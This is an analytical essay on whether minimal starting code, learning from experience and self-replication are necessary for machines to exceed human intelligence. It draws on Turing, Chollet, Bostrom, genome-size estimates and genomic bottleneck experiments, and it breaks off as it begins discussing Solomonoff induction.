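# Necessary Conditions for Artificial Systems to Exceed Human Intelligence: Minimal Code, Experience and Self-Replication

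## What the claim says and what would refute it

A condition is necessary for exceeding human intelligence if no machine could do so without meeting it. Three candidates recur in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), all drawn from how humans became intelligent. A person starts from a genome that holds less than a gigabyte of data, spends a lifetime learning, and belongs to a lineage that has reproduced for billions of years. The matching conditions for a machine are minimal code (the program it starts with is short and contains little knowledge of the world), learning from experience (it learns from the consequences of its own actions rather than from records of what others did or said) and self-replication (it makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies). Different authors have argued for different conditions, and the set of three is not any one author's proposal.

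The idea that human intelligence starts from little is about as old as the field. Alan Turing guessed in 1950 that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and proposed that machines might learn much as children do. Humans do start with little, but they have more inborn structure than this comparison suggests. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that people acquire most of their skills and knowledge during their lives, but holds that they are born with some assumptions about solid objects, agents with goals, small numbers and the geometry of space. Evolution can write into the genome only what affected survival and stayed true for a very long time, so on his account the inborn part is modest, ancient and largely common to humans and other primates. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also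 notes that the brain has a genetically coded structure at birth, and that neuroscientists could not yet say how much of it a machine would need.

### A route is not a requirement

The human case shows that one route leads to human intelligence, but not that a machine must take the same route. A condition is *sufficient* for a result if its presence guarantees the result, and *necessary* if its absence rules the result out. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, uses the example of a trip from Calgary to Vancouver. A scheduled flight will get you there, but so will a train, a car or a horse, so the flight is sufficient but not necessary. Someone who had met only one traveller to Vancouver, who had flown, could easily conclude that flying was necessary.

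No single feature of the human case is sufficient for human intelligence. Bacteria, for example, have reproduced for far longer than people have existed without developing it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called this kind of factor an INUS condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains that such a factor is not enough alone but is a necessary part of a set of conditions that produces a result, which other sets could also produce. If a short circuit sets fire to a house because something flammable lay next to the wiring, that fire would not have started without the short circuit, but lightning could also have burned the house down. Likewise, reproduction may have been necessary to the way human intelligence arose without being necessary to every way such intelligence could arise.

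Something that accompanies a result is also easily mistaken for its cause. In the encyclopedia's example, the presence of a man called Lambert goes along with good seminars. He may make them good, or he may just be good at picking them. This is a serious problem for self-replication because a digital computer can copy any program and its memory perfectly, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. Every machine smarter than people might therefore be able to copy itself, even if copying had no part in making any of them smart. The interesting claim is that a machine exceeds human intelligence *because* it replicates, and could not do so otherwise.

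### Three strengths of "only if"

People use "cannot" for very different kinds of obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives several examples, including these three: nothing can travel faster than light, one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, and you cannot leave the palace because the doors are locked. A law of nature rules out the first, but the second is impossible only with present aircraft, and the third only while the doors stay locked.

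Claims about what AI needs vary in the same way. The strongest, the impossibility claim, is that no possible system could exceed human intelligence without the condition. A single counterexample refutes it, even an impractical one, such as a design that would demonstrably work if given an absurd amount of memory. Chollet describes something close to this, a table that stores past situations with the right response to each and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. If the table covers the possible situations densely enough, it can handle any task with unlimited training data, such as any video game, even though it hardly generalizes. The table does not need to replicate, and it works the same regardless of whose actions filled it.

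The feasibility claim is weaker. It holds that no project people could actually carry out would succeed without the condition, so the giant table does not refute it. Refuting it takes a system somebody has built without the condition, or at least a plan for one that people could carry out. Simulated evolution, for example, might be able to produce intelligence but need more computing power than any real project could have. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated what it would take to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Starting from roughly 10^25 neurons in the world's animals, they arrived at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the day reached 10^16, and they judged that even a century of steady hardware progress would not close the gap. More efficient search would greatly reduce the computation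 needed, but they could not say whether it would do so by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

The cost claim, that the cheapest or quickest route includes the condition, is weaker still. A machine that surpassed humans without the condition would not by itself refute this claim, because a route that included it might have been cheaper or quicker. Refuting it requires comparing the routes. The cost claim is not strictly a claim of necessity, but it may matter most to someone deciding what to build.

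### What one observed case can support

Our own existence refutes a few claims, such as the claim that a small genome is too little to start from even with a body and a childhood. But it does not establish any of the "only if" claims, whatever their strength. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about evolution. The evolution of human intelligence implies that genetic algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary candidate solutions and select among them, are one way to produce intelligence, but not that they are the only way or the easiest.

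They also quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible well before people managed it. The comparison seems right as an argument for possibility, but it fails as an argument for necessity. Every animal that flew was alive, flapped its wings and came from parents, yet aeroplanes fly without any of these features. A single case has too many features to show which ones are necessary. Human ancestors also needed a cellular energy supply, which took a very long time to evolve, whereas engineers can run a computer on mains electricity. So anyone who defends one of the three conditions needs a further argument about mechanism that explains what the feature contributes and why nothing else could contribute it.

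Even as a demonstration that the route works, the human case is a bit weaker than it looks, because our having evolved intelligence does not show how reliably evolution produces it. Shulman and Bostrom ask the reader to imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded, exactly as they would if success were common. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should still raise confidence in human-level AI, since other facts, such as the timing of evolutionary steps and the abilities that evolved more than once, rule out many of the ways in which intelligence could have been exceedingly hard to evolve.

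### One domain or virtually all

"Exceeding human intelligence" can mean outperforming the best humans at one thing or at virtually everything. Under the first meaning, IBM's Deep Blue already shows that minimal code, learning from experience and self-replication are not necessary. It beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chollet uses it as his example of a system that consists entirely of built-in knowledge. It did not start nearly empty, learn chess by playing, or replicate.

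The conditions have to apply to the machine itself. One could argue that Deep Blue meets them through its engineers, who had small genomes, years of experience and a long line of ancestors. Chollet remarks that when an engineer writes down the solution to a puzzle as a program, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. But if the makers' history counts, every machine that people ever build meets all three conditions automatically, and no machine could refute the claim.

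Some single-domain cases are less clear-cut than Deep Blue and do little to refute the claim. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an online wiki entry, separates strongly superhuman performance (better than all humans by a significant margin) from weakly superhuman performance (better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time). One such case is OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. According to Chollet, it played a restricted version of the game with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

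The usual starting point for the broad meaning is Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the cleverest people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He leaves open how it is built, so it could be one digital computer, a network of them, or cultured brain tissue. The definition therefore doesn't assume any of the three conditions. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) applies a grid that separates breadth from depth, on which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo ranks as superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else.

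Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than Bostrom. Their artificial superintelligence has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts across virtually all domains. To indicate the scale, they suggest tens of thousands of people working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Bostrom compares a superintelligence with individual brains, and expressly does not count a company or the scientific community as one. A machine that met Bostrom's standard but not the higher one would refute a claim about exceeding any person, but leave open the same claim about exceeding a whole research field.

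No system has met either standard so far, although current models outperform people in a growing number of areas, including research mathematics since 2026. Evidence about the broad meaning therefore has to be indirect. Each time a system that lacks one of the conditions surpasses the best humans in another domain, it becomes harder to explain why the remaining domains would require that condition.

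### When the definition decides

The conditions can be made true without looking at any machine by building them into the meaning of "intelligence". Chollet's measure is the clearest example, and there are good reasons behind it. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can give a system skill by writing in the knowledge by hand, as with Deep Blue, or by training it on large amounts of data, as with OpenAI Five. Neither method shows that the system could handle something its makers had not prepared it for. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

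The formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. H(S) is the complexity of S, the shortest program that solves a task to the required standard. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given X as input. Chollet then defines the following quantities.

- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the starting system already supplies: [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S).
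- *Experience* is how much each new piece of data could reduce what the system still lacks, H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data), added up over all of training and divided by H(S).
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training: H(S | that program, starting system) / H(S).

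Roughly, each task then contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the valuable ones. Some invented numbers show how this works. Two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One picks the task up quickly, with experience of 0.5, and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. The other needs to see the same lessons again and again. Chollet counts a lesson every time it still has something to offer a slow learner, so its experience comes to 5.9 and its score to 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1. Anybody watching the two at work would see no difference in skill.

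On this measure, a system that learns nothing cannot be very intelligent, whatever it can do, and relying heavily on built-in knowledge or data lowers a system's score. Chollet states that comparing the highest skill two systems reach does not compare their intelligence. If "exceeding human intelligence" means exceeding it in his sense, learning is necessary by definition, and a model trained on most of the internet might outperform every human at everything and still not qualify.

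Chollet's account, however, doesn't support the requirement of minimal code. His measure of priors counts only information relevant to the task, so irrelevant material in a huge program barely lowers its score. He also thinks general AI systems should have the inborn human assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space written into them, because nothing can learn from data without assumptions about the data. He doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, favors the definition but doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, which seems a fair assessment.

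On a performance measure, by contrast, a hand-written system and a learned one get the same score if their results are the same. Genewein and colleagues use one such measure as a reference point. It comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and it averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. Learning may still be the only practical way to do well across so wide a range, since specialized methods tend to fall behind as the range grows. But that is an empirical claim, which evidence could refute. The three conditions are worth testing only if exceeding human intelligence is defined in some such way, as outperforming the best humans, with Deep Blue or a language model judged by what it can do.

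### Kraikivski's list

The closest published match to the three conditions is a list in *Seeding the Singularity for A.I* by Kraikivski (2019), a systems biologist at Virginia Tech. He proposes that an artificial intelligence could grow steadily on its own, from about the level of a microbe, if it can modify itself as it learns from data, acquire new kinds of skill, and expand or replicate itself. People would supply the first rules and some computing power, then not intervene. The programs could swap functions with one another, a bit like sexual reproduction, or duplicate a function and let the spare copy evolve a new use, as has happened in genomes. He presents this as a hypothesis to test in computer simulations and reports no simulation of his own.

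Only part of this overlaps with the three conditions. Replication is on both lists, though Kraikivski writes "expanding or replicating", so a program that merely grew would seem to meet his condition. He includes learning from any data, such as pictures that people have labelled, so the learning does not have to come from the system's own actions. Acquiring new skills is on his list but is not one of the three conditions. Minimal code is missing from his list. The nearest thing to it is the microbial starting point, which concerns how little the first program can do and not how short it is, since a long program can also do very little.

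He argues that the freedom to replicate, spread and gain new functions is "necessary" for an AI to show steady growth in its capacities and so potentially reach superintelligence. This claim applies only to systems that grow without human help. Nothing in his argument rules out a company building each new model by hand, larger than the last, until one surpasses humans. He supports the claim mostly by analogy with living things, which are again the single observed case. Near the end, he adds that conscious interpretation of what the system perceives is crucial for surpassing humans, though it is not among his three properties.

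### How developers build a language model

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns language models, and how they bear on the three conditions depends on how they are made. Developers first write a program that defines a neural network, which is a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, and a procedure for training it. The program contains almost no facts about the world. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. These weights start out random.

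In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in passages from a huge body of mostly human-written text. After each prediction, the training procedure shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next fragment a higher probability. After trillions of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people argue, because all of it helps predict text.

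Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers before using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing software, and receives a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, like whether the fixed software passes its tests. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make whatever earned the reward more likely, so nobody has to show the model the right steps.

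When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and releases the model. To use it as an agent, people run it inside another program that carries out the model's instructions with tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back as new text, and repeats this until the task is finished. During the task, the model can use what has happened so far because the record is in its input, but its weights don't change.

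The three conditions do not fit current language models neatly. The program and the weights are computer files, so copying a model is easy given access and enough hardware, but people usually do the copying. Pretraining is learning from records of what others wrote, while reinforcement learning is learning from the consequences of the model's own actions. A current model has been through both, so its successes alone do not show which was responsible. Whether the code is minimal depends on what counts as the initial code. If it is only the program before any learning, a language model comes close to meeting the condition, because that program is short and contains almost no knowledge. If it is everything the model has at release, the model is about as far from minimal as any software ever built, because the finished weights are enormous and full of knowledge.

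## Learning from minimal code: the argument from the genome

Turing (1950) wanted a machine to start with little because writing a finished mind by hand would take too long. He guessed that a machine could converse convincingly with about 10^9 binary digits of storage. At his own pace of roughly a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing. As a quicker alternative, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain has so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

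Turing did not expect the first child program to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution varies hereditary material and selects among the results. He thought this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

On Turing's own figures, the sixty programmers would eventually finish the job, so starting with a small program saves work but isn't strictly required. He also left open how simple the child machine should be. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of its memory.

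### Short program, little knowledge, little data

Turing's comparison of the child's brain to a new notebook conflates a short program, little built-in knowledge and little training data. A system can have one of these without the others. The program that trains a language model is short and contains almost no facts, but the model needs an enormous amount of text. Deep Blue was closer to the reverse, since it relied mostly on chess knowledge its engineers had built in and much less on learning from data. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of spiders, which are born ready to hunt. Spiders need very little experience because they have so much built-in knowledge.

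Whether people need little data to learn depends on what counts as data. Zador, a neuroscientist, mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many answers. But a child also takes in unlabelled data through its eyes and ears, and Zador allows that the total is quite large.

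The argument from the genome is mainly about program length. It is less about knowledge, since a short program can contain a lot of knowledge, and hardly about data at all.

### What fits in a genome

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, so each position in it can carry at most two bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, or base pairs. Zador estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least a thousand connections (synapses) each, which makes 10^14 connections. To record where one connection goes, one has to pick out a single neuron among 10^11, and that takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. The sums are then:

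- Genome: 3.1 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes.
- List of all connections: 10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes.
- Ratio: about 600,000 to 1.

So even if every base pair did nothing but describe the brain's wiring, the genome could hold less than two millionths of the list.

The 775 megabytes are an upper limit on the genome's information, because much of the sequence is repetitive. *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* puts the repetitive part at 53.9% of the complete sequence. Removing all of it would leave about 350 megabytes. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that only 23 million bytes of useful information remain once the redundancy is gone, less than in Microsoft Word. His figure therefore relies on a lot of compression beyond removing repeats.

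The figure for the wiring is probably too high. It leaves out the strength of each connection, which would add a few bits, but it also treats every conceivable wiring as equally likely. *Constructive connectomics* makes this point about the mouse, whose wiring would take roughly 10 terabytes to list in full. Real wiring has regularities that can make a description much shorter than a list. The ratio of 600,000 therefore compares the genome with a plain list, not with the shortest possible description of a brain.

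A genome can have room to specify every connection in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of the connections between them would need about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, roughly 2,000 times as many. Within an inbred strain, the wiring hardly varies from worm to worm.

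The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to encode rules that produce the wiring. Such rules can be extremely short compared with what they produce. "Connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size, though the pattern is uniform. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a generative model. They reject the popular picture of it as a blueprint because no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the finished body. A generative model is a kind of neural network that stores a compressed description of, say, horses, and can use it to produce pictures of new horses. In the same way, the cells of an embryo use the genome to produce a new individual of the right species that is never quite the same as the last one.

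### From a small genome to a small machine

People have drawn different conclusions from these numbers. According to Gizmodo, Kurzweil argued that about a million lines of code may be enough to simulate the brain. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger complains in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022) that some AI researchers, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, consider a gigabyte so small that they can ignore the genome and focus on learning. Zador thinks the genome holds most of what makes animals competent.

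The version of the argument that would make minimal code a necessary condition goes like this. Human intelligence starts from a genome of less than a gigabyte, which is far too little to describe a finished brain in full. The genome must therefore hold compact rules, and growth and learning must do the rest. So a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence must also start from compact rules and learn the rest.

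The argument's premises are about right, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The human genome is a single case, so it can show that starting with a small amount of code is enough, but not that starting with more would fail.

Zador notes that longer genomes were available to evolution, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as long as ours. He takes this as a hint that the limited size of the human genome is useful in itself. But even a lungfish-sized genome would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections of a human brain. Evolution probably never had the chance to try a large brain whose wiring was specified from the start, so the absence of such brains in nature is poor evidence that they would not work. Genome length is also a bad guide to intelligence across species, as the human genome is about average for a mammal.

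Comparing the genome with a program is difficult because it is unclear what to count as the machine's starting point. The genome is short, but evolution selected it over hundreds of millions of years by testing what Zador calls countless quadrillions of individuals. Training a neural network has to supply both what animals get from evolution and what they learn in life, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, much of a language model's pretraining takes the place of evolution, and the machine's counterpart to a genome is at least partly its huge set of trained weights. The training program alone gives a machine far less to start with than the genome gives a baby.

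The argument does not explain why starting from short code would contribute something that starting from long code could not. Theorems describe how well short programs can learn in principle, and current AI training code is already short, but neither point rules out starting from long code. Zador, Hiesinger and the brain researcher Danko Nikolić have each proposed a possible explanation.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

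Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the genomic bottleneck, and he thinks it improves the wiring rules that the genome passes on. His reasoning relies on overfitting, a standard problem in machine learning in which a system with too much freedom memorizes its examples without picking up the pattern. For example, a simple rule continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit those four terms perfectly and still predict 42, or any other number. Engineers use constraints, called regularizers, to push systems towards simpler rules, and a genome that cannot store every detail of the wiring might do the same to a brain. As a possible example, Zador mentions that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, as though both used the same general-purpose circuit.

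This gives some support to a short program, but Zador argues against starting with little knowledge. His main thesis is that most animal behaviour is inborn. Closely related species of deer mice, for instance, dig burrows of different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. He also explains why evolution would favour inborn behaviour. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up, the first will win, other things being equal. Learning is the better strategy when the environment changes too fast for genes to follow, or when it leads to better performance in the end.

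*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), a theoretical paper, uses the same idea to predict that animals should learn more after birth when the genome's limit is tighter relative to the complexity of the nervous system. Humans, with their long childhood, fit this well. The pattern would be hard to interpret, though, because a bigger brain is both harder for the genome to specify and more capable of learning.

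Near the end of his paper, Zador does claim that a brain-like structure is necessary for general AI, because what people want from it matches human abilities so closely. He compares it to an aeroplane, which outdoes a bird in speed and cargo but cannot dive into water and catch a fish. This claim concerns structure, so even if it were true, it would not show that minimal code is necessary. It is also weaker now than in 2019, when Zador could say that neural networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Language models have since gone far beyond that level without a genome-sized bottleneck and with only a loose resemblance to brains.

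### Testing the bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, built an artificial version of the bottleneck. A large network does a task, and a much smaller "genomic network" generates the large network's weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the large network's weights.

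They trained the two networks in alternation. The large network trained briefly on the task, and the genomic network then learned to reproduce the resulting weights. It could only approximate them because it was too small to memorize them. This approximation gave the large network its starting weights for the next cycle. They ran 500 cycles for handwritten digit recognition. They tested how well the large network performed with weights straight from the genomic network, before any further training.

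| Task | Compression of the weights | Performance before training | Performance of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider (video game) | up to about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | roughly double the untrained score |
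| HalfCheetah (simulated running) | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | effective, often by odd methods |

A network with random weights scores about 10% on the two picture tasks. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, performance before training fell to that level. The genomic network had therefore captured the arrangement of the weights, not just their typical size.

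These are impressive results about compression, but they only weakly support the idea that a machine has to start small. The ordinary networks began with random weights and still finished with better scores on both picture tasks. Finding the small genome also took a lot of training. Each of the 500 cycles used a sixth of the training images, for a total of about 83 passes through the whole set, while an ordinary network needed about 20 passes to reach 98%. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method differs from real evolution because what the network learns in its "lifetime" goes straight back into the genome.

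They had also hoped that compressed networks would learn faster, but mostly they didn't. On the photographs, the compressed network started at a higher level of performance, then improved at the same rate as any other network at that level. When they took a genome from the handwritten digits and trained the resulting network on pictures of clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than one with random weights.

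Other transfers went better. A network generated from the genome for photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass instead of 20. Copying all the trained weights directly worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which picks up simple visual features, the compressed version needed 3.2 passes to reach 50% correct and the direct copy needed 4.8.

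The running task is the best evidence that compression does something useful beyond saving space. When a simulated cheetah's network starts from random weights, it often learns to collect its reward by tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. The compressed networks learned only normal running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, neither kind of network did well at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster because the others had to unlearn odd tricks that no longer worked. However, the compression was less than fivefold, and a single simulated body is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

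*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a related effect in a network that grows by adding modules as its tasks get harder. With ordinary training, the newest modules had noticeably more complicated weights than the older ones, but generating the weights through a bottleneck kept the new modules as simple as the old. The task also affected how far the weights could be simplified. A memory task, in which the network compares an input with an earlier one, needed more complicated wiring within each module than determining whether a total is odd or even. If that holds more widely, some abilities may need a longer description than others.

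SciTechDaily quotes the researchers as saying that the human genome implies 400,000-fold compression, more than a hundred times their best ratio. Their method should reach higher ratios on larger networks, because the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. On present evidence, a bottleneck can help some systems generalize, which would be a reason to include one in a design. But systems without one can also learn to generalize, as the ordinary networks did on pictures they had never seen.

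### Hiesinger's growth argument

Hiesinger thinks the genome matters for the process it starts. Genes make products that change which genes become active next, and each stage of the embryo creates conditions that did not exist before. This process eventually produces the brain's wiring, which no one can read off the DNA, just as no one can find the shape of an apple tree in an apple seed. In the Brain Inspired interview, he says of such processes: "There's only one way to do it. You need to let it grow."

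Hiesinger's favourite illustration is Rule 110, a pattern drawn on squared paper. You start with a row of black and white squares and draw new rows beneath it, one at a time. The colour of each new square depends on the square above it and that square's two neighbours. Three squares can be black or white in only eight combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Yet it produces endlessly varied patterns, and a collaborator of the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram proved that, with a suitable first row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Hiesinger concludes that there is no formula for the thousandth row, so one has to draw all the rows before it. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, that no general method can answer every question about what the pattern will eventually do. It doesn't strictly rule out a faster way to reach a particular row.

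He contrasts this growth with the way engineers make neural networks. They fix the number of layers, fill in random weights and then start training, as if a brain grew to its adult size before it began to work. In an embryo, waves of activity pass through the brain and help shape its connections before any input arrives from the senses. After birth, growth and learning overlap, and during critical periods the brain must receive certain kinds of input, such as sight or speech, or some abilities never develop properly.

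Even if Hiesinger is right that nobody can work out a brain from its genome without running the process, it doesn't follow that a machine must start from something like a genome. Ordinary training is also a long sequence of small steps whose result nobody can predict without carrying them out, so in a broad sense engineers already let their networks grow. Once a process on a computer has finished, people can also copy the result. A copy of a trained model starts with everything the original had learned, without repeating the training.

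Hiesinger's own claims are more modest than his slogan. Several researchers do evolve artificial genomes that develop into networks, but he explains in the interview that the computation required grows quickly. Even with a few dozen genes, each candidate may need hundreds of simulated steps of development before anyone can test it, and then the genome has to mutate and develop again. This takes orders of magnitude more computation than deep learning and, as of 2022, had never given a better result. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he had also said that nobody had yet shown that evolving and growing a network produces anything deep learning cannot. He added that narrow AI had no obvious limit, and that "no shortcuts" applied to making a machine's intelligence *human*. He doubts that intelligence comes in levels. A machine that outperformed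 people at everything without thinking like them would not contradict his view, so his view can't show that such a machine must grow from a small genome.

### What the egg, the womb and the world add

The genome argument also assumes that the genome is what a person starts with. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist Myers (2010) attacks the crudest form of this assumption. He argues that if a seed starts a process and many later events add information to it, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. Similarly, you cannot work out how much information is in all the software that runs on a processor by counting its transistors. His example from the brain is the pyramidal neurons of the cortex, which share a general shape but differ in ways that the genome does not specify.

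An experiment with fish shows that some of the extra information is already in the first cell. In *Cytoplasmic Impact on Cross-Genus Cloned Fish*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2005) put common carp nuclei into goldfish eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. Carp normally have 33 to 36 vertebrae. The cloned fish had 26 to 28, the same as goldfish, according to Science News. Something in the egg had influenced how the embryo developed.

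Mitchell and Cheney explain how this can happen. The proteins that first read the genome are already in the egg, and they determine which parts of the DNA are accessible. The genome also doesn't have to describe how proteins fold or membranes stretch, because these follow from physics. But they also point out that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's contents. This limits what the fish experiment shows. The goldfish egg carried information that the carp nucleus lacked, but most of that information came from a similar genome.

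Hiesinger told TechTalks that a gigabyte of genome can produce far more than a gigabyte of information through growth. This is true if information means how complicated the result looks or how long a full list of its parts would be, but not if it means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the result. The thousandth row of Rule 110 looks intricate, but the rule, the first row and the number 1,000 are enough to produce it, so the shortest program stays short however long the pattern runs. If a brain has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than its genome and egg, the extra information must have come from outside or from chance. Much of it comes through the senses as a person learns a language, a neighbourhood and everything else.

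Myers's objection works against Kurzweil's million lines of code if they are meant to simulate a working adult. A program equivalent to the genome would at most produce something like a fertilized egg, without a womb, a body or anyone to talk to it. The objection is weaker against the more careful claim that people *start* from little, since that claim already assumes that the rest arrives later. But it does mean that the human case cannot show that a short program is enough by itself. A machine with an equally short program would need replacements for whatever the body and the world supply, and engineers might find it easier to write some of these into the program.

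### Nikolić's machine genome

In *Machines that Dream*, Nikolić (2015) gives a different reason for starting from something like a genome: people don't understand the brain well enough to design a mind directly. He points out that biologists mostly cannot predict how a change in DNA will affect an animal's behaviour, and that even a few simple equations can behave in ways nobody can foresee without running them. He considers trying out random learning rules and keeping the best, as evolution did, but thinks this would take too much computing power. He instead proposes AI-Kindergarten, which would get the rules from living things that already have them.

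Nikolić (2016), in *AI-Kindergarten*, first distinguishes what a system knows from the rules by which it learns. In ordinary AI, as he describes it, a few learning equations fill a huge "box" of stored knowledge, which in a neural network is the weights. He thinks that biological intelligence instead uses most of its memory for learning rules, and that its box holds only what matters in the present situation. A child who has played with a single toy car can see a car in a few simple shapes, and a moment later see a table with two chairs in the same shapes. Nikolić explains this as very fast learning, guided by rules that the child acquired earlier, which in turn came from inborn rules in the genes. A machine would need the same three layers, starting with a "machine genome", a set of rules for learning how to learn.

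Human trainers would supply the knowledge without writing it down. They would interact with the machine much as teachers do with small children, showing it which behaviour they want in which situation. The machine would then search for learning rules that produce this behaviour. Biology and psychology would help order the lessons, starting from the earliest stages of evolution. Long periods of computation, which Nikolić compares to sleep and dreams, would combine the lessons into one set of rules. He likens the method to selective breeding, except that the breeder starts with bacteria and plans to end up with dogs. In Vice, he suggested that this could shorten the evolutionary process to several years or decades.

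Turing wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. At one bit for each yes-or-no judgment, passing on as much information as the human genome can hold would take 6.2 billion judgments. One trainer giving a judgment every second, day and night, would need almost 200 years, though a thousand trainers could finish in about ten weeks. The real requirement may be much lower, because demonstrations carry more than one bit each and a machine does not need the genes that build a liver. But watching behaviour may not reveal the inborn rules behind it, since very different rules can lead to the same behaviour. The trainers also have no access to the rules in their own genes.

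Nikolić presented AI-Kindergarten as a plan and a patent application, without results from a working system. Developers have since used a similar teaching method, training language models on examples of good answers and on human ratings. But this training changes only the model's weights (Nikolić's box) and leaves the learning rules as people wrote them. In a later interview, *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he still says that AI lacks an adaptive level between its networks and its learning algorithms.

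Nikolić's plan also fits poorly with minimal code. The algorithms that people write for AI-Kindergarten are few and simple, so the machine starts small. But the machine genome is supposed to end up full of knowledge taken from biology, and learning rules, including those the machine acquires later, would take up most of the system's memory. Nikolić does claim that the extra layer of learning rules is necessary and that no intelligence can raise itself without learning from its environment. However, his argument about layers gives no reason to reject a good machine genome that engineers wrote directly, however long it was.

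## Whether a short program can be a powerful learner

A learner that may be the best possible can be defined in a few lines, but no computer can run it. Some short programs that can run come close to it in principle, but they need an impractical amount of computing time.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, described this learner in 1964. It watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each bit before seeing it. Every possible program counts as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from. In outline, the method works like this:

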